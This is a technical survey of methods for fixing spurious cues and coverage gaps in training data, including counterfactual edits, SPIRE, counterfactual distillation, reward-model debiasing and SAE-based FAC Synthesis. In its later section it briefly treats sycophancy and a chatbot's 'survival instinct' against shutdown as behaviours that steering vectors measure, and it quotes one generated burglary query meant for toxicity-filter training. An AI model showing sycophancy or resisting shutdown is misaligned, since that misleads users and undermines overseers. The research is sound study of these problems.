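The high scores on edited reviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits left detectable patterns. Text from other sources is a better test. Training BERT on the combined set instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

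Kaushik and colleagues did the same with sentence pairs from SNLI, with workers editing one sentence at a time. In many SNLI pairs, the second sentence alone contains cues to the answer. A classifier given only that sentence got 60.2% right after training on 8,300 unedited pairs, compared with 34.7% for always giving the most common answer. After training on the same number of pairs, most of them edited, it got 44.0% right. Editing a review took a worker about five minutes, and the project cost $10,778 in total.

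### Edits that change too few features

Later results on sentence pairs were less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited pairs improved accuracy on other datasets, but a similar number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. Edited pairs could also make models worse on examples designed to mislead them. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier research suggested, there is no obvious reason to collect edited pairs for training.

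Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, so that it contradicts the first. The word "two" occurs in both versions, so it has no correlation with the label in this pair, even though changing it to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. Editing makes unknown cues uninformative by leaving them unchanged while the label changes, and it does the same to any task feature the editors leave unchanged.

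Joshi and He analyze these edits for a linear model with several task features and a cue. If the edits change all the task features, the best-fitting model gives the cue a weight of zero and keeps the task features. If the edits change only some task features, the unedited ones also get a weight of zero. They prove that the resulting model can be worse than one trained without edits if the edited features carry too little of the information about the label.

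To see whether this happens with real edits, they sorted the SNLI edits by type. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited versions of a single type, and tested it on edits of every type. The columns show the type of edit in the test pairs.

| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Replaced phrases | Quantities | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
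| With replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training with insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points and lowered it on negations by 14. Training with replaced phrases transferred better to other kinds of change, probably because the category itself includes many kinds. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs, which reached five points.

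The number of edit types matters more than the number of edits. When Joshi and He kept the dataset at 1,400 pairs and added more types, accuracy on MNLI rose. When they added more edited pairs from the same collection, the benefit disappeared at around 2,000 examples, and ordinary pairs did better beyond that. Edited pairs also helped the better-pretrained model less. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited pairs and 59.7% with ordinary ones, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%. Two models from 2019 are weak evidence about current ones, but these results give no reason to expect hand-made edits to help more as models improve.

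Editors can also strengthen a cue. Contradictions were already the largest class among SNLI pairs with a negation in the second sentence, and their share was even larger in the edited data, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, RoBERTa's accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

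Asking for minimal edits may be part of the problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, looser changes to reviews, which produced more varied text. In some sentiment tests, training on these rewrites worked better than training on the hand-made edits.

### Adding and removing objects in photographs

If the cue is an object, an editor can cover it. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, which uses such edits to find a cue and then balance the data. SPIRE needs a dataset in which annotators have outlined the objects, such as the photograph collection COCO.

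A classifier trained on COCO detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people, but only 41.2% in photographs without them. When Plumb and colleagues hid the people in photographs that contained both a person and a racket, the classifier's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. Their method, SPIRE, calculates this percentage for every pair of objects and ranks the pairs, and a person then decides which of the strong patterns are spurious. In one picture, a heatmap suggested that the classifier ignored the person, but the classifier no longer detected the racket once the person was hidden.

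SPIRE balances the data by adding edited copies of images until the two objects appear independently of each other. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with 200 images and compare SPIRE with an older method that randomly removes one of the two objects from each image.

| | Original | With SPIRE's copies | With random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
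| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

SPIRE makes 80 copies of images that contain both a person and a racket, then removes the person from 40 and the racket from the other 40. It also makes 80 copies of images that contain neither, then adds a person to 40 and a racket to the other 40. With random removals instead, 62% of the images with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of the images without a person.

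The equal numbers also keep the edits from creating a new cue. Hiding an object leaves a mark, such as a grey box. If SPIRE hid only people holding rackets, every image with a grey box would contain a racket, and a classifier could learn to predict a racket from the box. Instead, half the images with a removed object contain a racket, and so do half of those with an added object.

This isn't always possible. If rackets and people rarely occurred together, SPIRE would have to add the missing object to some images and remove the one present from others. All of the images with an added object, and none of those with a removed object, would then contain a racket. Adding or removing a few objects also can't turn a runway into a street. For such tasks, SPIRE removes the cue from every image that has it and adds it to every image that doesn't. The grey boxes then correlate with the label exactly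 as the cue did.

When the classes are unequal and the cue is common with the label, SPIRE adds the same number δ of edited images to each of the two groups where cue and label disagree. The condition for independence simplifies to

*n*<sub>both</sub> · *n*<sub>neither</sub> = (*n*<sub>label only</sub> + δ) · (*n*<sub>cue only</sub> + δ)

which sets the odds ratio to 1. For the follicles, with "growing" as the label and "big" as the cue, this is 459 × 776 = (117 + δ)(155 + δ), so δ ≈ 461. An editor would have to make 461 small growing follicles and 461 big primordial ones. Edited images would outnumber genuine ones by about four to one in the first of these groups and three to one in the second, so any systematic fault in the edits would have a large effect.

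Plumb and colleagues report that SPIRE made classifiers more accurate on balanced data than earlier augmentation methods did, and that the improvement carried over to two other photograph collections. They tested only on unedited photographs, so a classifier could not score well by recognising edits. SPIRE's main limitation is that someone must be able to make the right edit. Covering an object is easy if annotators have outlined it, but a cue such as a follicle's size can't be removed by covering an object.

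### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation needs no outlines and no list of cues, because it searches for whatever change alters the classifier's answer. Bender and colleagues begin with a trained classifier and repeat these steps:

1. Take a training image and choose a label other than its own as the target.
2. Have a *counterfactual explainer*, a program built on a generative image model, edit the image until the classifier gives the target label.
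3. Show both versions to a teacher, who decides whether the task feature has changed.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training set with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.

Suppose the classifier relies on size and the image shows a small primordial follicle. The explainer enlarges the follicle until the classifier labels it "growing". The teacher sees that the follicle still has only one flat layer of cells, so the image is added to the training set as a large primordial follicle, exactly the kind of example the dataset lacks. The teacher only has to recognise the two stages and doesn't have to think of size as a possible cue.

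If the task feature has changed, the edit is legitimate. Bender and colleagues describe adding these images too, with the target label, but their pseudocode adds only the images that fooled the classifier.

They also need a way to decide which round produced the best classifier. Validation accuracy is a poor guide when the validation images share the training set's skew, so they use *feedback accuracy*:

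feedback accuracy = edits that the teacher accepts / all edits made from validation images

A classifier that relies on size gets a low score because the explainer can change its answer without touching the cells. As the classifier improves, the explainer has to alter the cells to change the answer, and the teacher accepts more of its edits.

Bender and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets. In the "smiling" dataset, they added a copyright tag to portraits and made it more visible when the person smiled. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect cancer in tissue samples, and the cue is the hospital that supplied them. For every dataset except the follicle dataset, they set the correlation strength to 0.96 and used 1,000 training images. The table gives average group accuracy. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC locate a cue in the network's activations and make the network less sensitive to it.

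| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
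| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The new method has the best result on four datasets, by a wide margin on the two with artificial cues. It leads the next best method by 1.6 points on blond hair and 4.1 points on follicles. Those leads are less secure, because two papers' results for ordinary training on the follicle images differ by nearly seven points.

The method also worked when the correlation was perfect, which left two groups empty and made reweighting impossible. The benefit was smaller for a network with good pretraining. On Camelyon17, a small network trained from scratch gained 23.4 points. UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, gained 2.7 points with full fine-tuning and 4.6 when the researchers trained only a final layer.

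### The teacher and the explainer

In a control experiment on the squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6, Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that accepted or rejected edits at random. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so extra images with unreliable labels do harm.

They also replaced their explainer, called SCE, with three older ones.

| Dataset | No explainer (ordinary training) | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
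|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

In five of the nine tests with an older explainer, the classifier stayed the same or got worse. Bender and colleagues say that these explainers sometimes fail to find an edit, produce edits that are too similar, or favour features that cover few pixels. The last problem could explain why ACE did well with the copyright tag but failed with the background of the squares. A curator can't tell in advance which kind of cue a new dataset contains, so an explainer that works for only one kind is risky.

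The comparison with other methods depends on what information each one received. In most of the experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. The competing methods had no oracle but received correct group labels, which the new method doesn't use. Bender and colleagues argue that this put their method at a disadvantage.

Access to the oracle seems to me a larger advantage than access to group labels. A group label gives one fact about one image, such as that a portrait shows a man. The oracle can already do the task without the cue, and every image it labels can help the student learn to do the same. The method also improved classifiers when the training data contained no artificial correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute this to other, unknown cues, but a student can also improve because a better-trained teacher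 labels more images for it. The comparison with a random teacher doesn't separate these explanations, because it changes the quality of the labels and keeps the images the same. They could separate them by having the oracle label the same number of randomly edited images.

Anyone with enough unskewed data to train an oracle could use the oracle as the classifier. The method is useful if a person can replace the oracle, and the evidence for that is limited. A human teacher improved the classifier on the squares, though less than the oracle did. Anybody can see which square got brighter, but judging thousands of edited follicles would take a pathologist a long time.

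The same question arises in a follow-up about rare classes. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, point out that a small class makes accidental cues likely. If a feature is unrelated to the label and present in half of all images, the probability that it has the same value in all *n* examples of a class is 2<sup>1−n</sup>, or about 1 in 500 for ten examples. But images have many features, and among 1,000 independent features of this kind, about two would match by chance.

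They trained classifiers with 100 examples of the rare class and 3,000 of the common one, then corrected them with 1,000 edited images. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of rare cases found with the share of rare-class predictions that were correct. On portraits labelled by smiling, F1 rose from 81.3% with balanced batches to 88.4% after correction, and on Camelyon17 it rose from 86.8% to 91.5%. With 200 rare examples and 6,000 common ones, the gain on smiling shrank to 1.4 points and the gain on Camelyon17 disappeared. The oracle had been trained on datasets without these shortages, so it had much more information about the rare class than the classifier it was correcting.

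### Generating images from people's descriptions

People can also describe what is missing and have a generative model make the images. Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* for photographs of 12 kinds of indoor scene. They showed crowdworkers heatmaps for 240 images and asked them to name a concept that had misled the classifier and one it should have used. In one example, the classifier mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the worker suggested that it should have used the camera. An image generator then received a prompt for an art studio containing a camera.

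Chai and colleagues ranked the generated images, preferring those that the classifier was unsure about and that did not resemble the misleading concepts. Adding the 1,500 top-ranked images raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%. Adding 1,500 images without the ranking lowered it to 86.44%. Accuracy was 87.42% when the concepts came from GPT-4 instead of the workers. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's concepts were too general, such as "computer" where a person would write "laptop".

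The gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the classifier relies less on spurious cues. The method may replace one spurious cue, such as a leather bag for museums, with another that works more often, such as a camera for art studios. The workers' images came from the validation data, and the additions brought the mix of objects in the training set closer to the mix in that data, which would also help a classifier that relies on objects. Accuracy on art studios without cameras would be more informative.

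Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, start from a known cue, the background. They cut out the object automatically and use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. Before training the classifier, they train the network to give similar internal representations to versions of a photograph that differ only in background. They then train the classifier with Group DRO, using group labels.

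| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The gain over deep feature reweighting, which needs no generated images, is clear only on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, skipping the step that aligns the versions lowered worst-group accuracy to 89.6%, below the 91.6% for Group DRO on the original photographs. The two training procedures may differ in other ways, and Alavi got only 86.3% with Group DRO on the same benchmark. Still, adding images with new backgrounds doesn't seem to have been enough by itself to beat reweighting on this dataset, and how the training procedure uses the images also matters.

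### Preference data for reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have chosen one and rejected the other. It gives each answer a score *s*, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that it assigns to a choice:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)</sup>)

If the chosen answers contain more jargon than the rejected ones, a reward model can reduce its training loss by scoring jargon higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct such biases in four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference data.

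For each feature, they looked for pairs in which neither answer had it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, so that the chosen answer was plain and the rejected one was, for example, full of jargon. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary conversations to the sets for lists and jargon, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result.

They then repeated their earlier test on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the share of pairs in which the models preferred the answer with more of the feature, and the share in which the models disagreed with most people. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

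| Feature | New pairs | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

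Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. A single round of fine-tuning on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness had similar effects. The models preferred jargon in just over 23% of pairs, down from 47.5% and close to the 20.9% for people. They preferred longer answers in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still well above the 33.7% for people.

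For lists and flattery, disagreement may have increased because there was little to correct. Before fine-tuning, the models preferred lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. Fine-tuning on the new pairs left them preferring both less often than people did. A curator who had first compared the models with people would not have added pairs for these two features.

The design of the new pairs makes this kind of overcorrection likely. The feature always appears in the rejected answer, so the models learn to penalise jargon, when the aim is for them to ignore it. The pairs also introduce a new cue, because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer. That cue can't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-4o had processed both answers in each test pair. But the instructions for adding a feature were the same in training and testing, so the models may have learned to recognise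 GPT-4o's way of adding jargon and may respond less to jargon from other writers.

SPIRE's rule of adding equal numbers suggests a remedy. In half of the new pairs, GPT-4o could add the feature to the chosen answer instead of the rejected one. Jargon would then be equally common in chosen and rejected answers, and so would GPT-4o's rewriting. These pairs would also be safer for a feature that people like in moderation, such as lists, because they would not train the model to score it lower.

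## Finding and filling missing features in training data

Reweighting and counterfactual editing deal with features that mislead a model. A dataset can also lack features the model will need. If a company trains a toxicity filter on requests for help with burglary and exam cheating, the filter may miss requests for drugs, even though nothing in its training data was misleading. The curator then has to cover many features rather than remove one known cue, so she needs a long list of features that matter for the task and a way to find out which ones her data lack.

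An expert could write this list of features for a narrow task such as classifying follicles, but nobody could write it for a chatbot that must follow any instruction. Several research groups therefore take the list from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their experiments use open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

### Measuring coverage

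*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FAC (feature activation coverage) Synthesis, which finds features that a dataset lacks and generates examples that contain them. The method is for post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a pretrained language model with a smaller dataset.

The main SAE in their experiments has 65,536 features and reads the activations halfway through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps only the 20 most active features. To get one number per feature for a whole text *x*, Li and colleagues take the feature's highest activation on any token *t*:

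*g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = max<sub>t</sub> *Z*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *t*)

Feature *i* counts as active in the text if *g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is above a threshold δ. The default threshold is zero, so a feature counts if it is among the 20 strongest on at least one token.

Most of the features are irrelevant to any given task. To select the relevant ones, GPT-4o-mini reads the ten passages on which a feature is most active, summarises them, and uses a written rubric to rate the feature's relevance as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". Only a "no" excludes the feature. For toxicity detection, GPT-4o-mini accepted a feature that is active on questions about whom it would be easiest to rob, and rejected one that is active on the word "According". When two people checked samples of the accepted features for three tasks, both judged the feature relevant in 84% to 86% of cases. Some ratings are odd, though.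 For "survival instinct", meaning a chatbot's reluctance to be shut down, GPT-4o-mini accepted a feature that is active when a user writes "How incompetent are you?"

The method then compares two datasets. The *seed data* are the examples that the curator wants to extend, and the *anchor data* are a broader collection that represents the task. Write *F*<sub>seed</sub> and *F*<sub>anchor</sub> for the relevant features that are active in at least one example of each. Then:

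- coverage = |*F*<sub>seed</sub>| / |*F*<sub>anchor</sub>|
- missing features = those in *F*<sub>anchor</sub> but not in *F*<sub>seed</sub>

For toxicity detection, the anchor data were 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations that includes deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. The comparison found 214 missing features. It cannot detect that a certain kind of toxic request is missing if the anchor data also lack it.

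### Generating the missing examples

For each missing feature, FAC Synthesis runs these steps:

1. Give a language model the description of the feature and ask for a few texts that express it.
2. Run these texts through the SAE, and pick the one on which the feature is most active and the one on which it is least active.
3. Show the language model this contrastive pair as a strong and a weak example, and ask for more texts.
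4. Discard the texts in which the feature is not above the threshold, rank the rest by activation, and keep the best.

For the robbery feature, one of the resulting queries asks what to steal from a rich neighbour's house without getting caught.

The contrastive pairs help the generator write texts that activate the missing features. For toxicity detection, the new texts activated 81.8% of these features when the generator saw the pairs, compared with 69.6% when it saw only the description. Raising the activation threshold from the default of 0 to 1 lowers these figures to 45.8% and 41.1%, so over two fifths of the features counted as covered at the default threshold are only weakly active. The comparison measures only coverage, so it doesn't show whether the pairs also lead to a better classifier.

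Li and colleagues also call these percentages coverage, but the denominator seems to be the missing features instead of all the relevant features in the anchor data. For example, the 81.8% is 175 of the 214 missing features.

### What a yes/no measure ignores

Suppose the anchor data contain five relevant features: insults, burglary, drugs, exam cheating and threats. The seed data contain 200 toxic queries, 100 about burglary and 100 about exam cheating, so coverage is 2/5 = 0.4. The curator adds one query for each of the three missing features, and coverage rises to 1.0. But even if half of the toxic queries in the anchor data contain insults, only one of the curator's 203 does, or 0.5%. Coverage would also be 1.0 if a hundred of her queries contained insults.

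It also doesn't take the labels into account, so a dataset can have full coverage and still contain a spurious cue, as the follicle images do. Filling gaps can even create such a cue. The published prompt for toxicity detection is used to generate only toxic queries, so if a feature was missing before, every example that has it is now toxic. A harmless question about protecting a house from burglars might activate the same feature as a request for help with burglary. The risk is greater for features about race or religion, because the rubric includes features that show users demeaning people for either, and some of these may also be active on neutral mentions of a group. The prompt also encourages slang, mild grammar mistakes and fillers like "lol", which could become cues for toxicity if they are rarer in the harmless training examples.

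The curator could prevent such cues by writing both a toxic and a harmless query for each missing feature, much as SPIRE balances its edited images. She could then measure coverage over combinations of feature and label. If all five features occur in both toxic and harmless queries in the anchor data, there are ten combinations. Her toxic queries cover five of them, so her coverage would be 0.5 unless her harmless queries also contained some of the features.

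Li and colleagues motivate their measure with an upper bound on a model's error, here the difference between its average loss on the real task and its average loss on the synthetic training examples:

error ≤ 2*C* · TV(*D*, *D*<sub>gen</sub>) + sampling error

*C* is the largest possible loss, *D* is the distribution of texts in the real task, and *D*<sub>gen</sub> is the distribution that the synthetic data come from. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event.

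This bound supports matching the distribution of the task, which is much more demanding than including every feature once. In the toy case, take the event "a toxic query contains an insult". Its probability is 0.5 in the anchor data and about 0.005 in the curator's data, so TV is at least 0.495 and the first term is at least 0.99*C*. The error can never exceed *C*, so even with full coverage the bound guarantees almost nothing. (A tighter version of the bound has no factor of 2, but would still allow an error of about half the maximum.)

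Li and colleagues simplify the problem of closing the distribution gap to one of coverage. A standard inequality bounds TV by a quantity that combines the divergence between the two datasets' SAE feature distributions with a term for differences in the texts that the features don't capture. The feature divergence is too hard to minimise directly, so they replace it with one that treats all features that occur as equally common. This simplified divergence is infinite if any feature is missing. Otherwise, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the number of relevant features in the new data to the number in the anchor data. Treating all features as equally common removes the problem in the toy case by definition.

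The sampling error is the difference between a model's average loss on everything the generator might write and its average loss on the *n* texts it did write. The bound for its expected size is

√(2σ²*H* / *n*) + *cH* / *n*

where *H* is the entropy of the synthetic dataset, a measure of how unpredictable its content is, and σ and *c* describe the spread of the losses. This part favours less variety, because a generator that always wrote the same query would have zero entropy. Li and colleagues use it to justify the contrastive pairs, which restrict what the generator writes. But their derivation shows only that a lower limit on the entropy falls, and the entropy itself can stay high when its lower limit falls. The theory is a reasonable motivation for trying coverage, but the case for it depends on the experiments.

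One experiment compared the yes/no measure with two alternatives. The toxicity classifier scored 62.60% with the yes/no measure, 61.74% when the measure used how often each feature was active in the generated texts, and 63.01% when it used how strongly each feature was active. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, about 4.4 points. Neither alternative compares a feature's frequency in the generated texts with its frequency in the anchor data, so this experiment doesn't test the problem in the toy case.

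### Results on four tasks

Li and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. For toxicity detection, a classifier ranked 2,853 real queries to chatbots, 7.33% of them toxic. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if toxic queries rank above harmless ones and would be about 7% for a random ranking. For reward modelling, they measured how accurately the reward model chose the better of two answers. For instruction following, they measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo itself.

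The fourth task, behaviour steering, involves adding a vector to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The two behaviours are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and survival instinct. The measure is the difference between accuracy with the vector added and accuracy with it subtracted.

| Task | Missing features | New examples | Baseline | Full human-labelled dataset | Best of seven other synthesis methods | FAC Synthesis |
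|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 200 | 38.97% | 49.59% | 58.83% | 62.60% |
| Reward modelling | 312 | 300 | 62.90% | 71.21% | 72.75% | 76.22% |
| Steering: sycophancy | 5 | 3 | 16.67 | 28.00 | 21.33 | 40.67 |
| Steering: survival instinct | 7 | 3 | −2.00 | 14.00 | 23.33 | 40.00 |
| Instruction following | 2,004 | 2,000 | 1.80% | 5.18% | 11.06% | 21.26% |

FAC Synthesis did better on every task than the other synthesis methods, which produced the same number of examples. The steering results are the least reliable because they rest on three new examples, and some of the other methods varied by more than 25 points between runs. In reward modelling, FAC Synthesis had the best average score but did poorly on reasoning questions, scoring 62.6% compared with 75.8% for another method, SynAlign.

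Elsewhere in the paper, the score for toxicity detection with the same base model is 49.12% instead of 62.60%. According to the appendices, the classifiers were trained differently. For the higher score, the researchers used LoRA, which trains small sets of additional weights throughout the network, and also trained the final layer. For the lower one, they froze the rest of the network and trained only the final layer. They used the frozen version for most of their further toxicity experiments because it tests more directly whether the new data make toxic and harmless queries easier to separate.

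Both results tables give the same baseline, 38.97%, so at least one of them compares classifiers that were trained differently. The reported gain of 23.63 points with LoRA may therefore come partly from training more of the network. Comparing FAC Synthesis with the other synthesis methods avoids this problem. It beat the best of them by 3.77 points with LoRA, which is within the variation between runs, and by 3.69 points with the frozen network, where results varied by less than a point.

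The method tolerates some errors in the feature descriptions. Flipping a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's relevance ratings at random lowered the LoRA score to 59.69%, and giving a fifth of the features the wrong summary lowered it to 58.85%. The wrong summaries removed almost all of the method's lead over SynAlign, which scored 58.83%.

### How much of the gain comes from coverage

Across synthetic datasets for toxicity detection, coverage correlates with the classifier's AUPRC at 0.95 (an appendix gives 0.93), and on the other tasks the correlation is between 0.72 and 0.88. Common measures of diversity are much worse predictors of performance on toxicity detection. The share of distinct words and variety in grammatical patterns correlate negatively with performance, at −0.58 and −0.66, while entropy over pairs of adjacent words correlates at 0.57. Measures of how widely the texts spread in an embedding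 space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, have only weak and inconsistent correlations.

These results are good evidence that varied wording is a poor guide to useful training data. They are weaker evidence that SAEs are useful, because coverage is the only measure that uses information about the task. GPT-4o-mini has already picked out the features that concern crime, drugs and harassment. A dataset with no queries on these subjects will have low coverage and will also train a poor toxicity filter, whatever tool the curator uses to identify the subjects.

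A better test controls the number of examples. Li and colleagues wrote queries for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. One version used one query per feature, and the other used a fixed total of 200 queries. In both versions, the classifier improved as more features were covered. The appendix gives an AUPRC of 45.60% for 30% of the features, 46.62% for 60% and 49.12% for all of them, but does not specify which version these figures belong to. With the total fixed, training on many features a few times each worked better than training on fewer features more often. Similarly, in Joshi and He's experiments on edited sentence pairs, adding new types of edit helped more than adding more edits of the same types.

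To find out whether the SAE matters, the researchers replaced parts of the method. These are LoRA results for toxicity detection:

| How the method chooses what to write about | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Clusters of ordinary embeddings with too few examples | 45.57% |
| SAE features chosen at random | 50.61% |
| Missing SAE features relevant to the task | 62.60% |

Random SAE features did about as well as Alpaca, an older method that prompts a language model for more examples (50.59%). The 12-point improvement from choosing missing, relevant features is the clearest evidence for the full method, but it combines the effects of choosing relevant features and choosing missing ones. Most of the 65,536 features have no connection with toxicity, so a random choice will mostly produce queries about other things. A control that chose relevant features at random, whether or not they were missing, would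 show how much of the improvement comes from filling gaps. The comparison with embedding clusters has a similar weakness, because the description of that baseline doesn't mention limiting the clusters to relevant ones.

### Other models and other tasks

The new examples also help models other than the one whose features were used to create them. Li and colleagues used Llama and its features to generate one set of queries, then trained the final layer of three models on that set. AUPRC rose by 10.15 points for Llama, 19.57 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 16.76 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For Qwen, queries based on Llama's features worked better than queries based on Qwen's own, by 1.60 to 5.13 points depending on which model wrote the queries.

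They interpret this as evidence that the three models share a feature space. But we would expect the same result if the examples were simply good ones. Queries about burglary, drugs and exam cheating should help any toxicity filter, just as they would if a person had written them, even if the models represent these subjects differently.

The paper compares FAC Synthesis with MAGPIE, a method that gets a language model to write both instructions and answers. A model trained on 2,000 FAC Synthesis examples had a win rate similar to the published result for a model trained on 300,000 MAGPIE examples. When the researchers trained a model on 2,000 MAGPIE examples, its win rate was only 6.65%.

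Two things make the comparison less impressive. First, FAC Synthesis needs data to discover which 2,000 examples to write, including about 711,000 queries to train the SAE, although a curator can reuse an SAE for other tasks. Second, the rubric that GPT-4o-mini received for choosing features included the information that the benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, "favors direct answers". The choice of features was therefore based partly on what scores well on the benchmark, which a general-purpose method like MAGPIE doesn't take into account.

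Preliminary results show much smaller gains on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before | 83.78% | 60.73% | 85.29% |
| GSM8K, after | 84.53% | 62.24% | 85.60% |
| LiveCodeBench, before | 12.21% | 6.87% | 10.69% |
| LiveCodeBench, after | 12.21% | 8.40% | 11.45% |

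All the programming scores are multiples of 1/131, so the gains are probably zero, two and one more tasks solved. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on processes spread over many layers, which features from a single layer can't capture. Another possible reason is that knowing which subjects are missing helps more with recognising toxic queries than with solving equations, where the model has to carry out a procedure correctly.

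### Selecting from examples that already exist

A curator with too much data can use the same features to choose a subset. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) do this in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, using an SAE with 131,072 features on a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their greedy method sorts the instructions from longest to shortest and goes down the list, keeping an example if it activates a feature that no previously kept example activates. If the list ends before there are enough examples, the method clears its record of covered features and starts again.

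Their second method, SimScale, is meant for larger subsets. It keeps an example if

|covered features ∩ features of the example| / |covered features| < 0.8

As printed, this condition soon stops excluding examples, because once the chosen examples cover a few thousand features, no single example can contain 80% of those features. The method would then choose almost the same examples as a rule that picks the longest instructions, unless the actual code divides by something else.

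Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on subsets of two instruction datasets. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the model followed every instruction that a program can check, such as using a keyword three times. #InsTag selects examples by tags that a language model assigns.

| | Alpaca, 1,000 | Alpaca, 3,000 | Alpaca, 5,000 | WizardLM, 1,000 | WizardLM, 3,000 | WizardLM, 5,000 |
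|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #InsTag | 20.70% | 22.37% | – | 25.51% | 30.87% | 32.72% |
| Longest instructions | 18.30% | 30.31% | 27.36% | 23.48% | 28.28% | 31.61% |
| Greedy selection by SAE features | 26.80% | 29.76% | 26.99% | 24.77% | 34.75% | 31.98% |
| SimScale | 23.48% | 28.84% | 29.02% | 25.80% | 29.76% | 33.46% |

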